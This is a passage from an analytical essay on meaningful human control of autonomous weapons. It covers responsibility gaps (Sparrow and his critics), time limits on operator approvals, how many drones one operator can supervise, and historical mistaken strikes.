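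Designers can change what operators see. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain kept the automatic search for usable missiles but removed the ranking from the next Tomahawk prototype, so operators had to compare the missiles themselves. Another common suggestion is to make operators commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This may help, but it does little for operators who have no evidence to support their answer. Holbrook's participants answered first and still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

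That makes requiring a second source the most promising remedy. Before approving the strike on the truck in the village, the operator would need confirmation from a sensor or observer that the targeting software had not already used. If the second source fails, its silence must not count as confirmation. The Tornado's silence should have meant "unknown", not "hostile". The British inquiry led to recommendations to check every aircraft's transponder after take-off and to warn the cockpit of every type of transponder failure, which would make the second source more reliable.

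Requiring approval for each engagement can also make a weapon ineffective. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took over authority for every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission, so the decision effectively made the Patriot unusable. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. With the convoy, a refusal lets a supply truck escape, which a commander can accept more easily than a missile getting through.

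A force can measure whether requiring approval is worth the drawbacks. In exercises, it could mix proposals it knows to be wrong with ordinary ones and count how many of the wrong ones its operators refuse. If they refused 60 of 100, and did as well in combat, the five mistaken strikes expected from 1,000 drones would fall to 5 × 0.4 = 2. If they refused only five, the expected number would be 4.75, and the force would have little reason to describe their approval as human judgement.

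## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed for an engagement no one approved

If an operator approves a strike on a farmer's tractor, investigators have an obvious person to question. Under the accountability requirement, a drone may hit the tractor without anyone's approval, so the requirement's supporters have to show that someone else can deserve the blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that nobody deserves the blame once weapons become autonomous enough.

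### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow, a philosopher, imagines that an advanced AI flies an aircraft and bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The sensors worked and the orders were clear. The software attacked for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead, and argues as follows:

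1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who is morally responsible for the people it wrongly kills.
2. Unless they were careless, the programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what the weapon would choose to do.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the order to launch did not determine that choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
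5. There is no other candidate.
6. Therefore it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He makes allowance for accidents and objects only to weapons that routinely leave nobody responsible.

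Programmers who warn the buyer that a weapon may attack the wrong targets pass the responsibility on to whoever uses it. If the weapon also learns from experience, blaming them for what it does would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that miss their target, and thinks the same is true of the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. But if a weapon really chose its own targets, the officer would have to answer for a choice the order did not determine.

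Punishing the machine would require making it suffer in a way that people would regret if it turned out to be innocent. If a machine could suffer like that, sending it to war in place of a soldier would not spare anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this argument, but even if there were a good reason to punish a machine, we would still not know whether any human deserved blame.

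Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape an adult's control but too immature to bear responsibility for killing. An army could blame the commanding officer anyway. That would give the victims someone to hold responsible, but Sparrow considers it unfair to an officer who did not control the weapon.

Requiring approval does not fully settle who is to blame. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer mislabels an aircraft and the pilot shoots it down, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame, even though a human made the final decision. The argument therefore also weakens the case for requiring authorisation, unless the person approving the attack can check what the machine reports.

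One could resist the argument by denying that weapons make choices at all. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's reasoning presupposes something incoherent. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that these weapons only carry out targeting rules, so whoever chose the kinds of target they attack has decided to kill. This argument is convincing for the drone over the valley road, which is not pursuing its own aims when it mistakes a tractor for a tank. But it does not settle whom to blame, because the people who told the drone to attack tanks did not decide to attack a tractor. It is also less convincing for the agents Davidovic describes, which break a commander's intention into smaller tasks by themselves.

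### A launch at 1% error and a launch at 20%

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny the premise about commanders and use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is clearly responsible for killings by the children his forces abducted and armed. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets them drive alone is responsible if the learner crashes. In both cases a person is to blame for something they did not control, because they entrusted a dangerous task to someone who was not fit for it.

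These examples work because handing over the weapon or the keys was already wrong. A commander who launches a well-tested drone may have done nothing wrong, so assigning blame requires distinguishing good launches from bad ones. Suppose two commanders each launch 1,000 drones. In tests, the first commander's drones struck the wrong target 1% of the time and the second's 20% of the time, so the expected number of mistaken strikes is 10 for the first and 200 for the second. Human crews attacking the same targets would make about 30.

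Both commanders can be practically certain that at least one strike will be mistaken, but neither knows which. If lacking control over individual strikes excused the first commander, it would excuse the second too. Yet the second clearly did wrong by taking far too high a risk.

Simpson and Müller judge which risks are acceptable by a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality requires of an engineered system. Engineers need not build a bridge that can survive a flood expected once in 300 years, and if such a flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Autonomous weapons must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. The first commander's drones meet the first condition, but the second commander's do not. Engineers are to blame if they build a weapon below the required standard, and public authorities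 if they fail to regulate it.

If the drones were as reliable as anyone could make them, Simpson and Müller would say that nobody is to blame for the first commander's ten mistaken strikes, and they find this acceptable. In effect, they also reject Sparrow's first premise. Sparrow could reply that the bridge collapsed in a freak accident, whereas ten mistaken strikes are the normal result of using these drones. But if that rules out the drones, an army must choose thirty mistaken strikes that it might be able to blame on someone over ten that it cannot. The army would struggle to justify this choice to the people at the other twenty targets.

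In practice, investigators can learn little about the software's error rate from a single death. Simpson and Müller compare this to a malaria drug that must not cause hallucinations in more than one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug exceeds this limit, and one dead farmer does not show that the software was worse than its tests suggested. Even three mistakes in 100 strikes would be weak evidence, because drones with a true error rate of 1% would make three or more in about 8% of such operations. A fair inquiry into the commander's decision would need the records of many strikes.

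### Tracing the strike to a person

A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of a crash, but is still to blame because they chose to drink. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier moment when the driver was in control. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend tracing to cases that involve several people and a machine. They deny that autonomy by itself breaks the connection between people and what a weapon does. They say designers should build the system so that people can always trace its actions to at least one human who helped design or operate it. Following the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, they also expect responsible people to understand the effects of their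 decisions and to know that others may blame them for those effects.

Their example is a system that steers airliners away from each other. Pilots normally defer to it but may sometimes need to override it. A pilot who could have checked beforehand whether the system allows an override, and did not, may be to blame for a collision they could no longer prevent. However, pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their job, that person may be responsible. In the case of the drone, the commander must therefore ask whether anyone tested the software in snow, and its designers must make it possible to find out.

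This is a good standard for deciding which weapons to use. A force should not launch a weapon unless it can name someone who understood the weapon well enough to answer for it. But Sparrow could accept the standard and reply that highly autonomous weapons will never meet it. Tracing also works only if someone was at fault earlier, as the drunk driver was for drinking despite knowing the danger. If the designers, testers and commander all acted reasonably, we can trace the farmer's death to their actions, but none of them deserves blame for it.

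Critics often worry that so many people work on an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. Heller replies that involving more people can make it easier to find one who knew about the danger. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The commander may not have known this could happen, while the programmer who tested the software did. Heller thinks a court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

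Sometimes, however, the necessary knowledge is divided between people. A tester may know that the software confuses tractors with tanks in snow, while a weather officer knows that snow is coming to the valley. Each passes on the information as instructed, but nobody puts the two facts together. Neither was reckless, although the force had all the information it needed to prevent the strike. It then makes sense to blame the institution for its poor procedures, which contradicts Sparrow's premise that there is no other candidate for blame.

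An institution can admit fault, pay compensation and change its procedures, but it cannot go to prison. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to how the risk is allocated, much as product liability law does. This could work well for compensation but works less well for blame, because a person does not become partly guilty just by having a share of the risk. Blaming the institution can also protect an officer whose job was to ensure that test results reached the people who planned the mission.

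### Adapting command responsibility

Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, looks for an answer in an existing legal doctrine. Commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Miller, a US Army lawyer, would define meaningful human control as whatever control commanders need to fulfil such duties. They must be able to:

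- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and area in which it operates;
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

This approach also denies Sparrow's premise about commanders, because it judges them by what they do before and after the strike. Miller accepts that nobody may be liable for a completely unforeseeable error, but argues that an error can be unforeseeable only the first time. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault, the command must find out why and try to prevent another such strike. A commander who fails to investigate and keeps using the bombs where they might malfunction could be criminally liable. The same duties would apply to an autonomous weapon, so investigators would need to be able to explain its software's decisions. If they couldn't, commanders would probably have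 to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

The claim that an error is unforeseeable only once is too optimistic. As with Work's similar rule, many strikes may go wrong before anyone notices the first. It can also be unclear what counts as the same error. Suppose the software mistakes a tractor for a tank in snow and later mistakes a bus for an army truck in fog. Whether the commander should have foreseen the second error depends on how broadly investigators describe the first. The commander has a new excuse if they describe it as a problem with tractors in snow, but not if they describe it as a problem with vehicles in bad weather.

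The doctrine of command responsibility also faces a legal obstacle, because it was meant for human subordinates who commit crimes, and a drone cannot commit one. Heller points out that if none of the people who programmed or operated the drone had the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires, there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish. If one of them did commit a crime, the doctrine applies as usual, and prosecutors would not need to identify that person by name. In the Naser Orić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided that it is enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control.

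The Lieber Institute article says that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, but also calls it a key way to hold commanders liable for them. Both claims can be right if the second is a proposal to extend the doctrine. Such an extension would be fair if it blamed commanders for their own failure to check, limit or stop the weapon. Similarly, a factory manager who ignores safety rules is to blame for an accident even without having operated the machine. But the punishment should fit that failure, and failing to check a weapon is not as bad as ordering it to kill a farmer.

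### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

All these replies leave some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. Heller argues that human soldiers also cause such deaths. A soldier who destroys an ambulance in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, and neither has one who kills a child after mistaking a stuffed animal for a grenade. War crimes require intent, knowledge or sometimes recklessness, so an honest mistake is a defence even if grossly negligent. Heller cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

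Heller concludes that the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they make more errors for which nobody is accountable than human soldiers do. This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects these weapons because of a gap they tolerate in ordinary warfare. But using it to decide which weapon to use can give an odd result, because it can count against the one that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose recklessness explains 21 of the human crews' 30 mistaken strikes and nobody is accountable for the other nine. If nobody is accountable for any of the first commander's ten, the drones make one more unaccountable error than the crews, although they make twenty fewer mistakes overall.

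The comparison is also limited to criminal guilt. A soldier who makes a grossly negligent mistake still deserves blame, and a superior can reprimand or dismiss that soldier. When a drone makes the same mistake, there may be no negligent person to blame. Drones could therefore leave a larger gap in moral responsibility than human soldiers do, even if both leave equally large gaps in the criminal law.

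In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo accepts that many mistakes in war already go unpunished but denies that this is inevitable. The law mainly punishes intended harm, governments often lack the will to pursue other cases, and the word "mistake" can hide failures in the whole targeting process. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can avoid feeling responsible. The analyst who underestimated civilian casualties may feel the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes the figure was sound.

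Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors. There are few statistics on how often humans attack the wrong target, and most forces use people and machines together. An engineer may label the training images badly, causing the software to propose the wrong target and an operator to accept it. Blaming the operator alone for this strike would be misleading. Bo expects criminal law to focus more on people who fail to supervise or stop a system, and on whether they could foresee the risks.

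Bo is right that an old gap does not justify a new one. But Heller's comparison does not require separating human errors from machine errors. A force could compare how many civilians it harms in similar operations with and without autonomous weapons, if it kept good enough records. A law that punished people for taking unreasonable risks would apply to the commander who launched at 20% error. To apply to the one who launched at 1%, it would also have to punish people for risks they were right to take.

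### Having to answer without being at fault

Someone can have a duty to answer for a death without being to blame for it. Simpson and Müller point out that a drug company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers hallucinations even if it was right to sell the drug. The commander who launched the drones at a 1% error rate could likewise have to explain the ten mistaken strikes to an inquiry and to the victims' families, and ground the drones until the inquiry is over. The state could pay compensation. These measures, unlike a prison sentence, would not treat the commander as a wrongdoer.

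How far this answers Sparrow depends on what the first premise requires. At one point Sparrow asks only that a person either accept responsibility for a killing or be "capable of being held responsible" for it. An innocent commander can accept responsibility in the sense of explaining the strike and making amends. But if the premise requires someone who deserves punishment, the commander does not satisfy it.

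Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone should agree in advance to take responsibility for what a machine does, in exchange for the social prestige of an office. They argue that this agreement can make a person responsible for the machine without having controlled it. This makes the arrangement fairer to the officer, who knows the terms and can turn down the post. But agreement cannot make an innocent person guilty, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence has not committed his crime. Junior officers may also find it hard to refuse such a post, in which case their consent means little.

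*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, by Reed, uses the term "imputed accountability" for holding people or institutions accountable for acts they may not have committed themselves. Reed thinks this is necessary because other forms of accountability are failing. People on the battlefield cannot make up for bad decisions during a weapon's development, many states do not review new weapons properly, and governments have not agreed on binding rules. But Reed acknowledges that a credible way to impute accountability will not be easy to achieve.

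The idea also covers both people who are at fault and people who are not. A minister who neglected to have a weapon reviewed did not commit the unlawful strike, but is at fault for the neglect, so imputing the strike to the minister is a form of ordinary blame. Imputing it to an officer who did everything properly is fair only if the consequences are ones an innocent person could reasonably have to bear, such as explaining what happened or giving up command of the drones.

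Choosing in advance who will be accountable can also provide a convenient person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which the public blamed operators who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

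In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled a reactor, and it partly melted down. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with a clogged pipe. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control, and the aircraft crashed within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

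Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from a mere scapegoat because the way a system is set up can direct blame at the operator even if nobody intends it to. Operators are not always blamed. When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators could not have known about the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Elish studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than how courts assign liability.

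With autonomous weapons, the person most likely to be blamed unfairly is an operator who approves each target without enough information to judge it. Requiring a human to authorise each attack can therefore put blame on someone who does not deserve it. A commander who answers for a weapon without approving its targets may be blamed just as unfairly if headquarters chose the drones, tested them and ordered the launch.

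Holding commanders accountable is fairer if they can see the test results, set limits on the mission and refuse to launch without being punished. Investigators must also be free to look beyond the commander. Suppose a commander asks for the drones to be tested in snow, but headquarters refuses and orders the launch anyway. The commander should still have to explain the farmer's death, but most of the blame belongs to whoever refused the test.

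## How time pressure limits the number of human decisions

It is hard to blame someone for a bad decision if they had no time to make a better one. Time also limits how many decisions a person can make at all, so an operator may be unable to approve each engagement when a weapon has to react quickly. For one person, the basic limit is:

number of decisions ≤ (time available − system delay) ÷ time per decision

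The time available runs from when the sensors detect a target to the last moment the weapon can still act. The system delay is the time the machines need for tasks such as confirming what the radar has found, displaying it and aiming. The number of human decisions is rounded down to a whole number, because an unfinished decision is of no use.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, flying at 850 metres a second, and the ship must engage it before it comes within 2 km. The missile covers those 18 km in 18,000 ÷ 850 = 21.2 seconds. If the system takes 5 seconds and the operator needs 8 seconds for a considered decision, the limit is (21.2 − 5) ÷ 8 = 2.02, so there is time for two decisions. The operator could authorise the engagement and then decide whether to call it off.

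If four missiles arrive together, the operator has the same 16 seconds to deal with all of them. Deciding on each one separately would take 4 × 8 = 32 seconds, so time would run out after two decisions. The operator therefore has to make a single decision that covers all four, which leaves 8 seconds to reconsider it.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Time left after system delay | Decisions that fit |
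|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 seconds | 2 |
| The radar detects the missile at 30 km | 27.9 seconds | 3 |
| The radar detects the missile at 10 km | 4.4 seconds | 0 |
| The missile flies at 300 metres a second | 55 seconds | 6 |
| Each decision takes 4 seconds | 16.2 seconds | 4 |

If each decision took 4 seconds, the operator would just have time to approve an engagement for each of the four missiles. But assuming faster decisions can easily make the authorisation requirement look feasible. The assumed decision time should come from exercises that measure how long operators need to spot a wrong proposal, rather than to press a button. Devitt argues that training can speed up intuitive reactions to some extent, but that nobody can speed up deliberate reasoning.

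A ship could also divide the four missiles among more operators, with two people handling two each or four handling one each. However, *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, reports from interviews that ships' combat systems operators expect the commanding officer to make every decision to use lethal force. Extra operators would help only if the commanding officer delegated that decision.

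### Choosing a mode on Phalanx and Aegis ships

Ships with the Phalanx gun already rely on one decision to cover several targets. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) explains that the gun can, on its own, search for, evaluate, track and fire at a target, then check whether it has destroyed it. A human normally controls the gun directly, but according to Horowitz, the operator can switch it to automatic if more threats approach than a person can track and engage. In the example, switching to automatic takes one 8-second decision, whether there are four missiles or forty.

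An operator who switches a ship's gun to automatic is judging that anything it is likely to fire at is a threat. If they wait until the radar shows missiles, they know what is coming but have only seconds to think. If the captain switches it to automatic an hour earlier, there is time to ask about friendly aircraft, but the decision then covers everything that flies near the ship during that hour.

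The Aegis combat system, which controls the radar and missiles on many American warships, lets crews make some of these decisions even earlier. According to Montgomery, crews load if-then rules, called doctrine statements, before a deployment and should update them when the ship moves to another region. The rules sort objects by position, speed, course, identity and response to an electronic challenge. For example, a rule might classify a fast object as hostile if it approaches the ship and does not answer the challenge. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 would have fitted that description.

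Aegis can choose a weapon and fire without human intervention. In the Lieber Institute article on battlefield maps, Carey cites Aegis as proof that commanders already choose among programs instead of approving every intercept. But Montgomery reports that the US Navy deliberately requires a human decision before Aegis fires. A key-operated switch can also disable the missile launchers. So in 2019, Aegis ships could work as Carey describes, but the Navy did not normally use them that way.

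One reason was that operators did not trust the system enough. They did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interacted, and they knew that weather and coastlines could make the radar show objects that did not exist. The lack of understanding is also a problem for anyone who wants to replace many approvals with one choice of mode, because a captain who does not understand the doctrine statements cannot judge what that choice will lead to.

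Montgomery uses a fictional attack to illustrate the danger of waiting for approval. An American destroyer passes close to Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, with Aegis set to require an operator's permission. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, which is too little time for a human decision if each one takes eight seconds.

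The story shows that such a rule could get a crew killed, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is. The Navy has a good reason for the rule, because a missile launched by accident near the reef could start a fight with China. Whichever setting the captain chooses, the important decision comes before the attack.

A captain with 16 seconds to decide can use what people have already learned about a system but has no time to investigate it. Devitt suggests preparing by slowing down fast systems in simulations, so that people can work through each of the machine's decisions before they deploy it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for certifying systems before the government awards a contract, to establish where they can be trusted and when they are most likely to fail.

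### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

A missile attack may be over within a minute. For longer operations, researchers use an estimate called fan-out, the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise. It depends on how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how long the operator needs to deal with it (interaction time):

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

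If a drone can operate alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5, because the operator can attend to four other drones during those 60 seconds.

In the example, each drone needs 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20% of the operator's time, so five drones would keep the operator busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four would take that to 80%, so three is a safer limit than five.

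The formula also assumes that no drone ever has to wait for attention. In practice, two drones may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one needs it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If drones wait an average of 15 seconds, fan-out falls from 5 to 3 (60 ÷ 30 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell describe even this as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not a prediction.

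In one experiment, twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones that attacked air defences. The experiment measured how long the drones waited for the operator's attention. Under a high workload, including this waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can control) by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the computer gave. Most of the waiting occurred because operators did not notice that a drone needed attention. Operators whose display recommended ways to spread out their busiest periods became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

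The smallest reduction, 36%, occurred when the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Noel Sharkey rejects this arrangement because the attack goes ahead by default. The arrangement saved time, but operators still overlooked drones that needed their attention. Only three people tested each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

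Averages can also hide short periods when too many vehicles need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that ten robots handling test tubes would take up 30.8% of one operator's time, because each needs 42 seconds of help in every 1,365 seconds. But it warns that such averages do not limit how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait. If three called together, the third would wait 84 seconds. Unlike a robot holding a test tube, a missile cannot pause for that long. Fan-out is therefore more useful for planning how many drones one person can watch on patrol than for planning approvals when many targets appear at once.

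### What operators managed in tests

For *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people did worse when it rose by eight and better when it fell by eight.

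If this also applies to targets, a sudden second wave could make an operator less accurate just when there are more decisions to make. But the participants were not trained operators, and they only had to keep track of drones. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring. They also consider it impractical to set the same maximum number of drones for all operators, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and how the drones behave.

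Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can deploy 100 robots of different kinds on realistic missions. They base this on field exercises that DARPA held at US Army urban training sites. According to Adams in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

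The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, but it does not show that one person can approve 100 strikes, because the commander did not make a separate decision for each robot. Adams told Oregon State University that commanders chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. If one play sends thirty robots to surround a building, one decision covers all thirty. If each robot then found a target and needed an 8-second approval, the approvals would take four minutes (30 × 8 = 240 seconds).

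The limits are much lower when operators deal with robots one at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier research that put the limit at eight to twelve robots, and explains that one operator can control more by sending a single command to many robots, because this reduces the interaction time per robot. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an older experiment with simulated robots in which adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight.

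### Pressure from the enemy and pressure from choice

On 30 January 2024, the American destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi missile in the Red Sea. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) reports that the missile came within about 1.6 km of the ship and that such missiles probably travel at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, it would have reached the ship in about five seconds.

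The crew may have had more than five seconds to decide, because they may have detected the missile much earlier. A defence official would not explain why the ship had not used its longer-range weapons, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Still, the crew could not slow the missile down, and waiting could have led to deaths. According to the *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper*, at least 30 countries have defences with supervised automatic modes for attacks that come with so little warning.

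Armed forces also put themselves under time pressure by attacking more targets at once or trying to act faster than the enemy. Devitt reports that defence companies promote "kill chain acceleration", which means speeding up military action beyond the limits of human thought. Anduril has advertised its Lattice software as letting soldiers "move with machine speed". As US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall wanted AI to reduce the work of identifying targets by hand and so shorten the kill chain.

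Suppose the commander with ten drones has forty minutes to attack the ten supply trucks, and an operator needs two minutes to study each truck. One operator can approve all ten attacks in twenty minutes. If the commander instead attacks four such convoys at once with forty drones, one operator would need eighty minutes, which is too long. But the commander could assign four operators or attack fewer trucks. A lack of time is a good reason to drop the approvals only if neither option would work.

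The time pressure on a force depends on what would happen if it waited. If a ship's crew wait too long, the incoming missile hits them, whereas a commander who delays an attack on supply trucks lets some of them deliver their supplies, which is usually easier to accept. Some attacks fall between these cases. The small missile that Work describes was meant to find launchers that come out of hiding, fire and move away. Delaying an attack on such a launcher might allow it to fire at a town, so the enemy can impose time pressure even on an attacking force.

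One side's speed can also force the other to hurry. Devitt cites the military writer Mick Ryan, who lists ever faster planning, decisions and action among the main trends in modern war. An army that takes two minutes over a decision may lose soldiers to one that takes ten seconds. This is a serious argument for speed, but a commander could use it to justify dropping every approval. To skip an approval, the commander should have to show that the particular delay would put people at risk or lose something important.

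People may have created the conditions for a sudden attack long before it happens. In Montgomery's story, the destroyer's crew has almost no time to respond to the missiles, but the United States had already chosen to send the ship close to the reef and to set Aegis to wait for permission. Under the accountability requirement, the mission's planners can be asked to explain both decisions, even if nobody on board could have done anything in the last five seconds.

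### When communications fail

If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the time its operator has to make further decisions drops to zero, even if the drone stays in the air for another hour. Everything the drone does from then on depends on decisions people made before the link failed.

Carey says jamming is so routine near the front line in Ukraine that human involvement often ends when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact, and the drone finishes the attack alone. By then a human has normally approved the target and loses only the chance to change their mind. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes ten seconds to cover 300 metres, which is long enough for a tank crew to start climbing out to surrender.

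Losing the link to a drone matters more if nobody has chosen a target yet. *Defining Autonomy*, by the American think tank CSIS, reports that most drones crash or drift off course if they lose their link. According to CSIS, no fielded drone can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine.

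Unlike a ship under missile attack, a force whose drones lose the link to their operators can often choose not to strike. If it sends drones into an area where it expects jamming and lets them attack without a link, it has chosen to do without human approval. The choice between an unapproved strike and no strike is harder if the force's own soldiers are under attack and only the drones can help them.

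A data link might have eased the Pentagon's worries about the missile that searched for launchers. According to Work, it would have allowed the missile to receive further human input, but it would also have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

If a weapon may attack without a communications link, people must rely on the limits they set beforehand. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires testing and other measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stay within the intended time and area. Paul Scharre, in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023), calls this a softer requirement than the earlier version's "ensure". It is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every situation.

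Some drones can keep communicating under radio jamming because they trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands. Carey acknowledges this exception but argues that approval still cannot be the main safeguard, because modern electronic warfare removes the conditions that approval needs. Fibre-optic drones weaken that argument wherever a cable can reach the target. They do not give the operator more time or attention, but the operator in the ten-truck example already has enough of both. If the cables reached the road, the operator could approve all ten strikes in twenty minutes, even under heavy jamming.

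## How environment, uncertainty and the size of the threat change the number

Apart from the time available, the value of another human decision depends on how likely the weapon is to choose the wrong target, whether a person would notice the error, and how much harm a mistaken strike or a missed threat would do. If the commander's drones trail fibre-optic cables, one operator has time to approve all ten strikes on the supply convoy. Seven of the trucks are on a road that the enemy has closed to civilians. If the software seldom makes mistakes there, the operator's approval will seldom change anything, but in the village refusing one strike could save a family.

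### A bombed embassy and two lost helicopters

Missy Cummings flew F/A-18 fighters for the US Navy before she became a professor of robotics, and she has run experiments on Tomahawk and drone operators. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she uses two mistaken attacks to show how uncertainty affects what human control can achieve.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty people. The intended target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav supply agency, was about 500 yards away. Cummings thinks the attack should have involved little uncertainty, because a building does not move and planners can study it for days or weeks.

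The other attack took place on 14 April 1994 over northern Iraq, where American F-15 pilots were enforcing a no-fly zone. They mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One controller on a radar aircraft had let the helicopters into the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was in contact with the F-15s didn't know this. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

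Cummings concludes that the most important human decision comes at a different time in each kind of attack. With a fixed target, it is the final approval by a senior official, who consults lawyers. The pilot can still call off the attack, but is busy flying the aircraft and avoiding enemy missiles. With a moving target that appears suddenly, nobody has approved the attack beforehand, so someone must decide on the spot whether to strike, when stress and haste make people overlook evidence.

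Planners can know exactly where a building is without knowing what is in it. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, described three failures. The method used to locate the intended target, a supply agency, was badly flawed, none of the databases for checking targets had the embassy's correct location, and the reviewers caught neither mistake. According to USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, a 1992 map showed no building at the embassy's new site, and a 1997 map showed an unidentified one. Both still placed the embassy in old Belgrade. Another reviewer with the same maps and databases would have found nothing wrong.

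Yet some people did know. A reporter at the briefing said that American diplomats had been inside the new embassy during the previous three years. In the Black Hawk case, a controller on the radar aircraft knew, and a call to that controller would probably have saved the helicopters. Another fighter pilot taking a quick look might have repeated the mistake. In both cases, whom the decision-makers asked mattered more than how many decision-makers there were.

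### Civilians and clutter

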